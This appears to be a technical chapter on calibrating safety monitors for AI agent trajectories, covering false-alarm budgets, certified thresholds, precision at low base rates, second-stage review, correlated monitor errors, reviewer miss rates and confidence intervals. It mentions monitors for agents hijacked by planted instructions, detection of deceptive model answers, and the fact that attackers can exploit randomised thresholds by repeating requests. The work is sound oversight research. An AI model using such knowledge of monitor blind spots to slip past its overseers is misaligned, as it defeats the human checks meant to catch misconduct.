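A hard limit on the false-alarm rate F is easier to justify when choosing one monitor's threshold than when ranking many probes, especially if reviewers have time to check only a limited number of alarms. The company sets the limit α and chooses the threshold that gives the most hits while keeping F at or below α. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* calls this the Neyman–Pearson approach and assumes that the base rate is unknown. In practice, the evaluator lowers the threshold until F reaches α, which requires only negative examples.

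Setting a false-alarm budget still implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1 in 1,000 trajectories is bad, limiting the running example's monitor to a false-alarm rate of 1% is the best choice when a miss is about 68 times as bad as a false alarm. A limit of 0.1% is best when a miss is only about 10 times as bad. A company that picks 0.1% because it sounds careful may be accepting far more misses than it would if it compared the harm from each error directly.

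A simple way to apply a 5% false-alarm budget is to set the threshold so that it flags five of 100 benign trajectories. The threshold depends on which 100 are sampled, so its true false-alarm rate is above 5% about 62% of the time and above 10% about 6% of the time.

### Certifying a threshold

Gao allows for this by choosing a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is within the budget with 95% confidence. The method ranks the scores of the calibration negatives:

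1. Score m independent negatives and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Choose a rank r, and raise an alarm only on scores strictly above the r-th highest. Without ties, this flags r − 1 of the calibration negatives.
3. Compute the chance that a threshold chosen this way has a true false-alarm rate above α.
4. Use the largest r for which that chance is at most 5%. If even r = 1 fails, set no threshold.

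For the third step, let x be the score that a share α of all negatives exceed. The true false-alarm rate is above α only if the threshold is below x, which means that at most r − 1 of the m calibration negatives scored above x. Each negative does so with probability α, so the chance is the binomial probability of r − 1 or fewer successes in m trials. For r = 1, it is the probability that none of them scored above x, or (1 − α)ᵐ. Setting this to at most 0.05 gives the smallest usable calibration set:

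m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α).

| Budget | Negatives needed | Alarms allowed among 1,000 calibration negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 38 |
| 1% | 299 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | no threshold possible |

The company could therefore use its 1,000 benign trajectories to certify a false-alarm budget of 5% or 1%, but not 0.1%. Certification also lowers the hit rate. With a certified budget of 1%, the monitor in the running example would catch roughly 45% of bad trajectories, compared with 56% if its true false-alarm rate were exactly 1%.

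The loss is larger with the minimum number of negatives, which is 59. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget then has to be the highest of their scores, and a new negative exceeds that only one time in 60 on average. The monitor would use about a third of its budget and catch roughly 64% of bad trajectories instead of 80%.

The method predates language-model monitors. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* applies a version of it to any method that produces scores, using held-out negatives to set the threshold and held-out positives to measure the errors. The certificate doesn't depend on the shape of the scores' distribution, but it does assume that the calibration negatives are independent and that the negatives in use come from the same distribution. Because of the independence assumption, ten near-identical trajectories count as closer to one case than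 to ten.

### Tied scores

The word "strictly" in the second step matters when scores are coarse. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 benign trajectories from 1 to 10, giving 20 of them a 9 or 10 and 150 of them an 8. For a 5% budget the rank is 39, and the 39th highest score is 8. Flagging only scores above 8 gives a false-alarm rate of 2%, while flagging the 8s as well gives 17%. The strict rule stays within the budget but leaves more than half of it unused.

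Huang and colleagues had both problems with monitors that sort agent runs into a small number of risk levels. In their original code, a rounding error let tied scores past the threshold, which inflated the false alarms and hits of several monitors. In the corrected results with a 10% budget, 25 of the 48 monitors raised no alerts on the test runs. For these monitors, so many successful runs had reached the highest risk level that alerting on it would have exceeded the budget.

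Randomisation could use up the false-alarm budget exactly. In the judge example, flagging one in five of the trajectories with a score of 8 would bring the false-alarm rate to 5%. The general Neyman–Pearson solution includes this kind of randomisation, but Kramár and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit it by repeating a request until it gets through. A judge with finer scores, such as an average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, avoids the need to randomise.

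### Monitors that check every step

When a monitor raises an alarm at the first step that scores above the threshold, it flags a trajectory if and only if the trajectory's highest step score is above the threshold. The evaluator can therefore calibrate the threshold on the highest score from each benign trajectory, without knowing how the steps depend on one another.

Schirmer and colleagues calibrate monitors of this kind with conformal risk control, a method that limits the average error rate. It selects the most lenient threshold for which

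(safe sequences flagged + 1) / (safe sequences + 1) ≤ α.

This requires only 19 safe sequences for a 5% budget, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With 1,000 safe sequences, it allows 49 alarms at 5%, compared with 38 under the certificate above.

The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 sequences and a 5% budget, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for nearly half of all calibration sets, though usually not by much. With only 19 sequences, the true rate has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that, like the certificate, keeps the rate within the budget with high probability.

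Both versions kept false alarms within their limits in experiments on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. As expected, the average version caught more of the wrong mathematical solutions than the other. Schirmer and colleagues compared them with two versions of a more elaborate method that trains a separate model for every step. One of these exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% when monitoring Mistral 7B's solutions.

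Calibration cannot make up for poor scores. On one dataset, a monitor using a scorer trained for that dataset caught nearly all the harmful text. On another, a monitor using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations. The scores that took the least compute were the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own words. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, a monitor using them caught around half of Mistral's wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% when a separate model trained to check each step provided the scores.

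The same method can limit misses instead, by calibrating on unsafe sequences and choosing the strictest threshold that stays within the limit, but it then doesn't limit false alarms. Finding enough unsafe sequences may also be hard when misconduct is rare, since certifying a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 independent ones.

A single threshold also doesn't adjust for any change in scores during a run. If scores drift upwards, long benign runs will produce most of the false alarms, and a company whose agents start taking on longer tasks will exceed its false-alarm budget.

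### An audit of four monitors

Gao tested certified thresholds in four settings, with budgets of 5% and 10%. The table shows the results for monitors that combine a model's activations with a predictor based on the visible text. F and H were measured on separate test cases after the thresholds were fixed.

| Target | AUC | Calibration negatives | F and H, 5% budget | F and H, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
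| High-stakes user requests | 0.957 | 69 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals by a small Llama model | 0.935 | 372 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Agents hijacked by planted text (AgentDojo) | 0.80 | 100 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| Failed tasks by a web agent | 0.87 | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required a hit rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it. The causes and remedies differ between settings.

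The clearest problem for the web agent, which worked in a customer-management program, was a shortage of negatives. Its units were task templates, and only 23 negative templates were available for calibration. A 10% false-alarm budget requires 29, and a 5% budget requires 59. The thresholds were therefore infinite, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Reporting its false-alarm rate as 0% would be correct but very misleading. Conformal risk control would have allowed a threshold for the 5% budget, but with a 31% chance that the true false-alarm rate was above 5%.

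A shortage of negatives probably also hurt the monitor for high-stakes requests. With 69 negatives in the calibration set, the threshold for the 5% budget had to be their highest score, and the monitor flagged 0.7% of the test negatives. It used less than a quarter of either budget, so a larger calibration set might well have allowed a lower threshold and more hits, though Gao attributes the missed requests mainly to overlapping scores.

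Overlapping scores are a more convincing explanation for the refusal monitors, which had 372 calibration negatives. Gao also tried uncertified thresholds on the activations-only version. At the 5% budget, this raised the hit rate only from 72% to 75%, so better calibration could not have brought it to 80%. At the 10% budget, the hit rate reached 81%, but with a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. More calibration data might therefore help at 10%, but reaching 80% at the 5% budget would require a monitor that separates the cases better.

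Some of the test requests in this setting had also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that had not, the combined monitor's hit rates were about the same, at 71% and 77%.

In AgentDojo, the distribution seems to have changed between calibration and test. With a 10% budget, the activation monitor was certified to have a false-alarm rate below 8.9%, but it flagged 14 of the 75 test negatives (18.7%). The text-based and combined monitors each flagged 15 (20.0%). Gao calculates that 14 or more false alarms would occur only about once in 570 trials if the calibration and test cases were independent draws from the same distribution. The two sets used different user tasks. If cases that share a task tend to trigger the monitor together, that dependence could explain some of the excess, but it would also make the certificate unreliable.

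Overlap was also a problem in AgentDojo, where none of the main monitors caught more than 2 of the 38 positives at the 5% budget. The result also depends on the unit counted, which was a set of up to ten attempts at the same case. With a single attempt per case and a new threshold, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 positives at the 5% budget with no false alarms.

One group can account for most of the false alarms even when the overall rate is low. At the 5% budget, the text-based monitor flagged 2.7% of AgentDojo's negatives overall, but two of the 14 (14.3%) set in a simulated Slack workspace. Those two were the only false alarms. With so few cases, the true rate for the Slack group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. The certificate covers only the overall rate, so a company that wants to protect each group of users needs enough negatives from each.

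Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, found a larger shift. The study tested a classifier meant to stop planted instructions from spreading between agents by flagging any reply that closely resembles the documents the agent has retrieved. Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two models. Neither threshold flagged any of the 192 legitimate calibration replies, but on legitimate replies to new request templates they flagged 15 of 192 and 69 of 192. The calibration replies came from only 24 templates, so they provided far fewer than 192 independent cases. The stricter threshold also caught only 1 of the 19 replies that had passed on the planted instruction, compared with 11 at the default threshold.

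### Choosing the threshold on the test set

If AgentDojo's thresholds had been set on its test cases, nobody would have noticed the excess false alarms. The evaluator would have raised the threshold until only 7 of the 75 negatives were flagged, then reported a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. A threshold chosen to meet a false-alarm limit on the test set will meet it there, however many false alarms it would produce on new cases.

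The result is flattering even when nothing changes between test and use. Suppose the evaluator places the threshold at one of the test negatives' scores, so that exactly k of the m negatives lie above it. The reported false-alarm rate is k/m, but a new negative from the same distribution exceeds the threshold with an average probability of

(k + 1) / (m + 1).

When the reported false alarm rate is 1%, the expected rate is 1.1% with 1,000 negatives and 2.0% with 100 negatives.

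When developers choose among many monitors by their test results, luck further inflates the chosen monitor's score. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They note that the version that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. Reporting that version's score would have overstated the design's performance, because the developers had no way to pick that version in advance.

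They are less strict with their cascades, in which a probe decides the cases with very high or very low scores and a language model decides the rest. They varied the cascades' thresholds and took the lowest errors from the test data, arguing that this does little harm because they varied only one parameter. That is plausible for a large test set, but they also report wide error bars, and the lowest error on a noisy curve tends to underestimate the true error.

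The rates reported for a threshold can be wrong even if the threshold was fixed in advance. Xiao found that the rates for all 21 published configurations of the resemblance classifier were interpolated from a ROC curve instead of calculated by applying the stated threshold to the cases. Applying the threshold directly changed the false-alarm rate for 19 of them.

The company in the running example could use 500 of its benign trajectories for calibration and the other 500 for the test, keeping related trajectories in the same half. A threshold certified at 5% would then allow at most 16 alarms among the first 500. If the company lowers the threshold after a disappointing test, it has used the second 500 for calibration too, and it needs new benign trajectories to measure the false-alarm rate.

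## From error rates to the alarms that people must review

A false-alarm budget limits the share of benign trajectories that a monitor flags. People reviewing the alarms also need to know how many to expect and how many will be real. Both numbers depend on how common misconduct is.

### Precision and the base rate

Suppose the company runs 100,000 trajectories a month and 1 in 1,000 is bad. With H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 bad trajectories and 4,995 of the 99,900 benign ones. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are correct, so precision is 1.6%, compared with 76% in the company's test.

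The precision formula given earlier, πH / (πH + (1 − π)F), yields the same figure. Its two terms are the shares of all trajectories that become true and false alarms, and dividing the first by the second gives a version that is easier to reason with:

true alarms / false alarms = [π / (1 − π)] × (H / F).

The first factor is the odds that a trajectory is bad before the monitor scores it, and the second is how much an alarm multiplies those odds. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 999 and an alarm multiplies them by 16. For half the alarms to be real, the multiplier must be 999, so even a monitor that caught every bad trajectory would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

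The table follows the running example's monitor to stricter thresholds, assuming bell curves with equal spread.

| Base rate | Precision at F = 5% (H = 80%) | Precision at F = 1% (H = 56%) | Precision at F = 0.1% (H = 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 86% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 36% | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 0.56% | 2.7% |

A monitor with low precision can still save reviewers a lot of work. At F = 5%, the alarms cover about 5% of the traffic but 80% of the bad trajectories. Reviewers therefore find one bad trajectory in every 63 they read, instead of one in every 1,000. If each review takes five minutes, they spend about five hours for each bad trajectory they find and 423 hours a month in total. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad trajectory does.

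Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation that generates 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would give a precision of only 66%, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would give about 2%. The hit rate matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

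Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms a day. One security officer might have time to read them all, but Axelsson expected that an officer who found at most two real intrusions a day would soon ignore every alarm. He knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

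Measured results from the contest for software that detects early cancer in the oesophagus show the same effect. Jaspers and colleagues report that the winning entry had an AUC of 0.920. At a hit rate of 90%, its precision was 32% on the full test set, where about one image in eight showed cancer, but 3.5% when there were 100 healthy images for each cancerous one. The formula predicts nearly the same drop. A precision of 32% on the full set implies a false-alarm rate of about 27%, which gives a precision of 3.3% at the 100-to-1 ratio.

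### Estimating the base rate from the share flagged

A company rarely knows its base rate, but it does know what share of its traffic the monitor flags. This flag rate is made up of hits and false alarms:

flag rate = πH + (1 − π)F = F + π(H − F).

Solving for the base rate gives

π = (flag rate − F) / (H − F).

In the example, the monitor flags 5.075% of trajectories, so π = 0.075% / 0.75, or 0.1%.

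When positives are rare, this estimate is very sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate. If the monitor's false-alarm rate on the company's real traffic were 4% instead of 5%, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of 1.4%, fourteen times as high. If it were 6%, the estimate would be negative. The company would have to know F to within about 0.04 percentage points to estimate the base rate to within half its value. An error in H matters much less, since a true hit rate of 60% instead of 80% would change the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.14%.

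Even if the company knew F exactly, the number of false alarms would vary by chance from month to month. The standard deviation would be about 69, almost as large as the 80 true alarms. A month with 80 extra alarms could mean that misconduct has doubled, or the increase could be due to chance.

A stricter threshold makes the estimated base rate less sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate, because false alarms make up a smaller share of flags. At F = 0.1%, the monitor would flag about 127 trajectories a month, 27 of them bad. If the true false-alarm rate were a fifth lower than the company believed, the estimated base rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.17%. The same relative error at the original threshold raised it to 1.4%.

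Reading a random sample of the alarms is usually better. If 1.6% of them are real, then 1.6% of the 5.075% flagged, or 0.08% of all trajectories, are bad ones that the monitor caught. Dividing by the hit rate of 0.80 gives a base rate of 0.1% without using F. This requires careful reading, because a reviewer who wrongly confirmed 1 false alarm in 20 would report about four times as many bad trajectories as the monitor had caught.

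### Checking the alarms a second time

The company can also have a person or a stronger model do a second check of only the flagged trajectories. Suppose this reviewer confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones.

| | Bad | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100 | 99,900 | |
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 72 | about 250 | 22% |

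The second check multiplies the odds by a further 0.90/0.05, or 18. The two stages together have a hit rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. With a threshold strict enough to reach that false-alarm rate on its own, the monitor would have caught only about 37% of bad trajectories. But the reviewer can't recover the 20 bad trajectories that the monitor missed, so the first stage needs a fairly lenient threshold.

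The reviewer's rates must be measured on flagged trajectories. A test on ordinary traffic gives the right rates only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the monitor's, so that a benign trajectory the monitor wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other to mislead the reviewer. Often the errors are not independent, since an authorised deletion that looks like sabotage to the monitor may also worry a careful person. If the reviewer confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 5%, about 1,000 would remain after review and precision would be below 7%.

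In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, the language model instead classifies the requests that the probe is uncertain about, and the probe classifies the rest. The language model can therefore catch attacks that the probe would have narrowly missed, whereas a reviewer who reads only alarms can remove false alarms but can't catch missed attacks.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade sent less than 10% of requests to Flash. It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash more requests than the best setting did increased the error, so the probe seems to have classified some requests more accurately than Flash. The error bars are wide, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

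When positives are rare, a company may not want a probe to flag the highest-scoring cases on its own. In the running example, where 1 trajectory in 1,000 is bad, only 21% of alarms are real even at a threshold strict enough for F = 0.1%. That threshold flags about 127 trajectories a month, so sending them to the second stage too would add little work.

A language model doesn't remove the base-rate problem either. In Kramár and colleagues' test, Flash caught 91% of short attacks and flagged 0.3% of ordinary short requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were an attack, only about 3% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

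### Averaging the scores of several monitors

Instead of running two monitors in sequence, the company can run both on every trajectory and average their scores. The benefit depends on r, the correlation between the two monitors' scores among trajectories of the same kind. If r is high, averaging helps less, because the benign trajectories that get high scores from one monitor mostly get high scores from the other too. Evaluators should compute r separately for bad and benign trajectories, because pooling them adds the correlation that comes from both monitors scoring bad trajectories higher than benign ones.

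Suppose both monitors have the same d' and their scores follow bell curves with a variance of 1. Averaging keeps the distance between the centres at d', but reduces the variance to

(1 + 1 + 2r) / 4 = (1 + r) / 2.

Dividing the distance by the new standard deviation gives

d' of the average = d' × √(2 / (1 + r)).

The table applies this to two monitors with the running example's d' of 2.49.

| r | Increase in d' | d' of the average | H at F = 5% | H at F = 1% |
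|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 3.52 | 97% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 15% | 2.87 | 89% | 71% |
| 0.78 | 6% | 2.64 | 84% | 62% |
| 1 | none | 2.49 | 80% | 56% |

Adding more monitors helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Combining n equally good monitors multiplies d' by √(n / (1 + (n − 1)r)), which never exceeds 1/√r. At r = 0.78, any number of monitors would raise d' by at most about 13%.

If two monitors' errors are uncorrelated and the weaker one's d' is less than 41% of the stronger one's, a simple average of their scores performs worse than the stronger monitor alone. Giving the weaker monitor a smaller weight avoids this.

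Averaging monitors' scores is also better than combining their yes-or-no verdicts. If two independent monitors each have H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, requiring both to raise an alarm gives a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. Averaging their scores and setting the threshold for the same false-alarm rate would give a hit rate of 76%.

In July 2026, Apollo Research tested combinations of models on its coding-agent trajectories and found that averaging severity scores from different models consistently beat averaging repeated scores from the same model. Repetition averages out a model's random variation but not its systematic errors, and the largest models already vary little from run to run. Some pairs of cheap models beat a single run of an expensive one. One pair that Apollo recommends, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano, costs about 4 cents per trajectory, compared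 with 42 cents for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The best combinations always mixed models from different makers. Claude Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference severities. Adding OpenAI's GPT-5.5 raised this to 0.91, and adding Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo chose these combinations on the same data it used to score them, so the true gains are probably smaller.

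Apollo also measured the correlation between the models' errors, where an error is the reference severity minus the model's score. It reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. If r were 0.78, adding a second Claude model would raise d' by only 6%.

However, these correlations only approximate r. If the reference severity for a trajectory is too high, every model that scores it correctly appears to err in the same direction, which inflates the correlation. Two models that both underrate severe incidents and overrate minor ones would also have correlated errors, even if their scores were unrelated among trajectories of the same severity. An evaluator using the formula should therefore label trajectories as bad or benign and compute r within each group.

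Apollo found that the advantage over repetition was clearest in the average distance from the reference severity. Part of that advantage may be of little use to a company that sets its own threshold. If one model scores everything a point too high and another a point too low, averaging them brings the scores closer to the reference, but calibrating the threshold would also correct for either shift. The modest improvement in rank correlation is the better guide.

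Correlated errors weaken a second check even more than they weaken an average. Suppose a second-stage model has H = 0.90 and F = 0.05 on all trajectories, and its scores correlate at 0.78 with the monitor's. It would confirm nearly half of the monitor's 4,995 false alarms, and precision would rise from 1.6% to only about 3%, compared with 22% if the errors were independent. A company that uses a Claude model as its monitor should therefore probably use another maker's model for the second check.

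### How reliably people find rare cases

A human reviewer's hit rate can depend on how often there is something to find. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects, and found that they were surprisingly poor at it when tools seldom appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

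Of the alarms a person reviews, the share that are truly bad is the monitor's precision, which is 1.6% in the example. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of bad trajectories in a trial where half the cases are bad. If the fourfold increase applied here, the reviewer would miss 40% in real work and confirm 48 of the 80 true alarms instead of 72. Raising the monitor's precision might therefore help reviewers find more bad trajectories as well as save them time.

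Other studies have found high miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of searches or fewer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity might not explain the whole difference.

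When targets are rare, people usually find a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that this pattern suggests a stricter criterion, and that people also seem to stop searching sooner. A stricter criterion would make sense if misses and false alarms did equal harm, but in this kind of work misses usually do much more.

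Boredom may be a large part of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 times for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. The 10% group missed more targets, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of this difference. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't control when people's minds wandered.

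*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that made people wait before answering, split each display into two parts or showed people which areas they hadn't looked at. None of these remedies removed the low-prevalence effect, and studies of having two people do the same search have had conflicting results.

Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In another block, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback after each answer. About half the students saw the 50 scattered through the block, all containing a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a target to 25%. The rest saw the 50 together in the middle of the block, half of them containing a T. Both versions raised the hit rate on the original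 displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier experiment with bursts of frequent targets had also raised the hit rate, but with more false alarms.

The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students searched for both a T and an O, planting mostly one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Further experiments suggested that planted targets work by making the target seem more common, and that feedback alone contributes little. Airports already use a similar system, which adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance.

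A company could do the same by mixing known bad trajectories into its review queue. Adding 475 to the 5,075 alarms would raise the share of bad trajectories from 1.6% to 10% and increase the reading by about 9%. It would also show what share of the planted trajectories reviewers catch. It is uncertain how much the reviewers' hit rate would improve, because the experiments used visual searches that took a few seconds each, while reading an agent's transcript is slower and depends more on judgment. If the planted trajectories only showed agents deleting files, they probably wouldn't help reviewers much in noticing leaked credentials.

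## How many test cases are needed, and how to compare two monitors

A second test with the same number of new cases would give somewhat different hit rates, false-alarm rates and AUCs. A 95% confidence interval shows how much they might differ. It is a range calculated so that, if the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

### Intervals for hit rates and false-alarm rates

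The textbook 95% interval for a rate p measured on n cases is p ± 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This works well for tests with thousands of cases. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated smaller tests and found the intervals too narrow. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a monitor flags nothing, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

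The Wilson interval avoids these problems and is almost as easy to compute:

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] / (1 + 3.84/n).

The falsification probe tested on AgentDecept caught 7 of 37 positives at its strictest setting, or 19%. With only 37 positives, the Wilson interval for its true hit rate runs from 9% to 34%.

The exact binomial interval contains every true rate for which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. For 7 in 37, it runs from 8% to 35%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. The exact method is safer for claiming that F is below some limit, because its coverage never falls below 95%, whatever the true rate.

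The monitor in the running example has a Wilson interval of 74% to 85% for H and 3.8% to 6.5% for F. At 100,000 trajectories a month, the interval for F corresponds to about 3,800 to 6,500 false alarms.

### When a test finds no false alarms

As with certified thresholds, the calculation starts from (1 − F)ⁿ, the chance of no false alarms among n independent negatives. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible, which is close to

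3 / n.

By the rule of three, a monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 negatives could still have a false alarm rate as high as 0.3%. At the company's volume, that rate would produce 300 false alarms a month, alongside the 80 or so bad trajectories the monitor catches.

The rule also applies to misses. In the study of restaurant recommendations, Qwen3-Next 80B caught all 57 flawed recommendations in the condition where it had its highest false alarm rate. If those 57 judgments were independent, the rule would limit its miss rate to about 5%. But they came from three runs on each of 19 tasks. If Qwen nearly always gives the same judgment each time it sees a task, the test has effectively only 19 independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as about 15%.

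### The standard error of d'

An error in H turns into a larger error in z(H), especially when H is close to 0 or 1. The usual approximation, which Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, trace to Gourevitch and Galanter, accounts for this by dividing by the height of the normal curve, φ. With P positives and N negatives,

SE(d')² = H(1 − H) / [P × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [N × φ(z(F))²].

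In the running example, φ is 0.280 at z(H) and 0.103 at z(F). The two terms are 0.0102 and 0.0045, so the standard error is 0.12 and the interval for d' runs from 2.25 to 2.72. The criterion's standard error is half as large, so the interval for c runs from 0.28 to 0.52.

The bad trajectories contribute more than two-thirds of the variance, even though there are five times as many benign ones. Adding another 200 bad trajectories would reduce the standard error to 0.10, while adding another 1,000 benign ones would reduce it only to 0.11.

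Jeff Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d'*, calculated the exact distribution of d' by listing every possible count of hits and false alarms with its probability. He found that the usual confidence interval is quite accurate with at least 50 to 100 cases of each kind. For a d' near 5, up to 1,000 may be needed before the choice of correction for rates of 0 and 1 no longer affects the result.

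Suero and colleagues are less favourable to the approximation. They simulated tests with 20 to 80 cases of each kind and computed the variance from the observed rates, as an evaluator would have to. The approximation severely overestimated the variance in some plausible situations. They recommend Jeff Miller's calculation instead, which a computer does instantly.

### The standard error of an AUC

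The Hanley–McNeil formula needs only the AUC (A) and the numbers of positives and negatives:

SE(A)² = [A(1 − A) + (P − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (N − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (P × N).

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both outscore one random negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one random positive outscores two random negatives. The formula estimates them as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which assumes the scores follow a particular distribution. The formula is useful for checking a published AUC or planning a test.

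DeLong's method is a better choice when the evaluator has the scores, because it doesn't require that assumption. The evaluator computes the share of negatives that each positive outscores, and the share of positives that outscore each negative, counting ties as half. The squared standard error is the variance of the first set of shares divided by P, plus the variance of the second set divided by N. The nine trajectories used earlier to draw a ROC curve are far too few, because their AUC of 0.825 has a standard error of 0.15, which gives an interval that starts at 0.53 and ends above 1.

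A bootstrap is better when cases come in groups, or when the measure has no simple formula for its interval, such as the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The evaluator draws as many cases as the test had, with replacement, and recomputes the measure. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The bootstrap is still unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for rates and F1 scores were too narrow in small samples. If a monitor separates its few test cases perfectly, its AUC will be 1 in every resample, so the interval will have no width.

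### An AUC of 0.600 from 27 positives

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's low confidence in its own answers indicates deception. Models answered questions and then rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely their answers were to be correct. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and answers and flagged deceptive responses. The belief score treats a low rating as a sign of deception. An alternative score uses the average probability that the model assigned to the words it wrote.

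The table compares three of the published bootstrap intervals with Hanley–McNeil intervals. All three come from DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios that pressure models to deceive.

| Model and score | Flagged / unflagged | AUC | Published interval | Hanley–McNeil interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, belief | 117 / 129 | 0.884 | 0.842 to 0.922 | 0.840 to 0.928 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, belief | 27 / 106 | 0.600 | 0.500 to 0.696 | 0.476 to 0.724 |
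| GPT-OSS-20B, word probability | 33 / 256 | 0.754 | 0.680 to 0.820 | 0.655 to 0.853 |

For Qwen, the two methods give nearly the same intervals. For GPT-OSS, with about 30 positives, the Hanley–McNeil intervals are at least 25% wider than the bootstrap intervals. Ties may explain some of this difference for the belief score, because they usually make an AUC vary less than the formula predicts. They can't explain it for word probabilities, which hardly ever tie. The flagged responses may have had more similar scores than the formula assumes, or the bootstrap intervals may be too narrow with so few positives.

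With 27 positives, the test can't show whether GPT-OSS's belief score is useless or modestly informative. The published interval for the score starts exactly at 0.500, which is chance level, and the interval from the other method extends well below that.

Asad and colleagues write that word probability outperforms belief here, but warn that only 33 responses were flagged. The two AUCs were also computed on different cases, because belief reports were usable for 27 of the 33 flagged responses but only 106 of the 256 unflagged ones. If the missing responses were unusually easy or hard to classify, the comparison is biased, and neither interval accounts for this. Computing both AUCs on the 133 responses that have both scores would be fairer.

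### Cases that are not independent

All these formulas assume that the test cases are independent. Repeated runs of one task, turns of one conversation and rewordings of one prompt are not. If a monitor misses a theft because the agent gave a file an innocent-looking name, it will probably miss the theft in other runs that use the same name.

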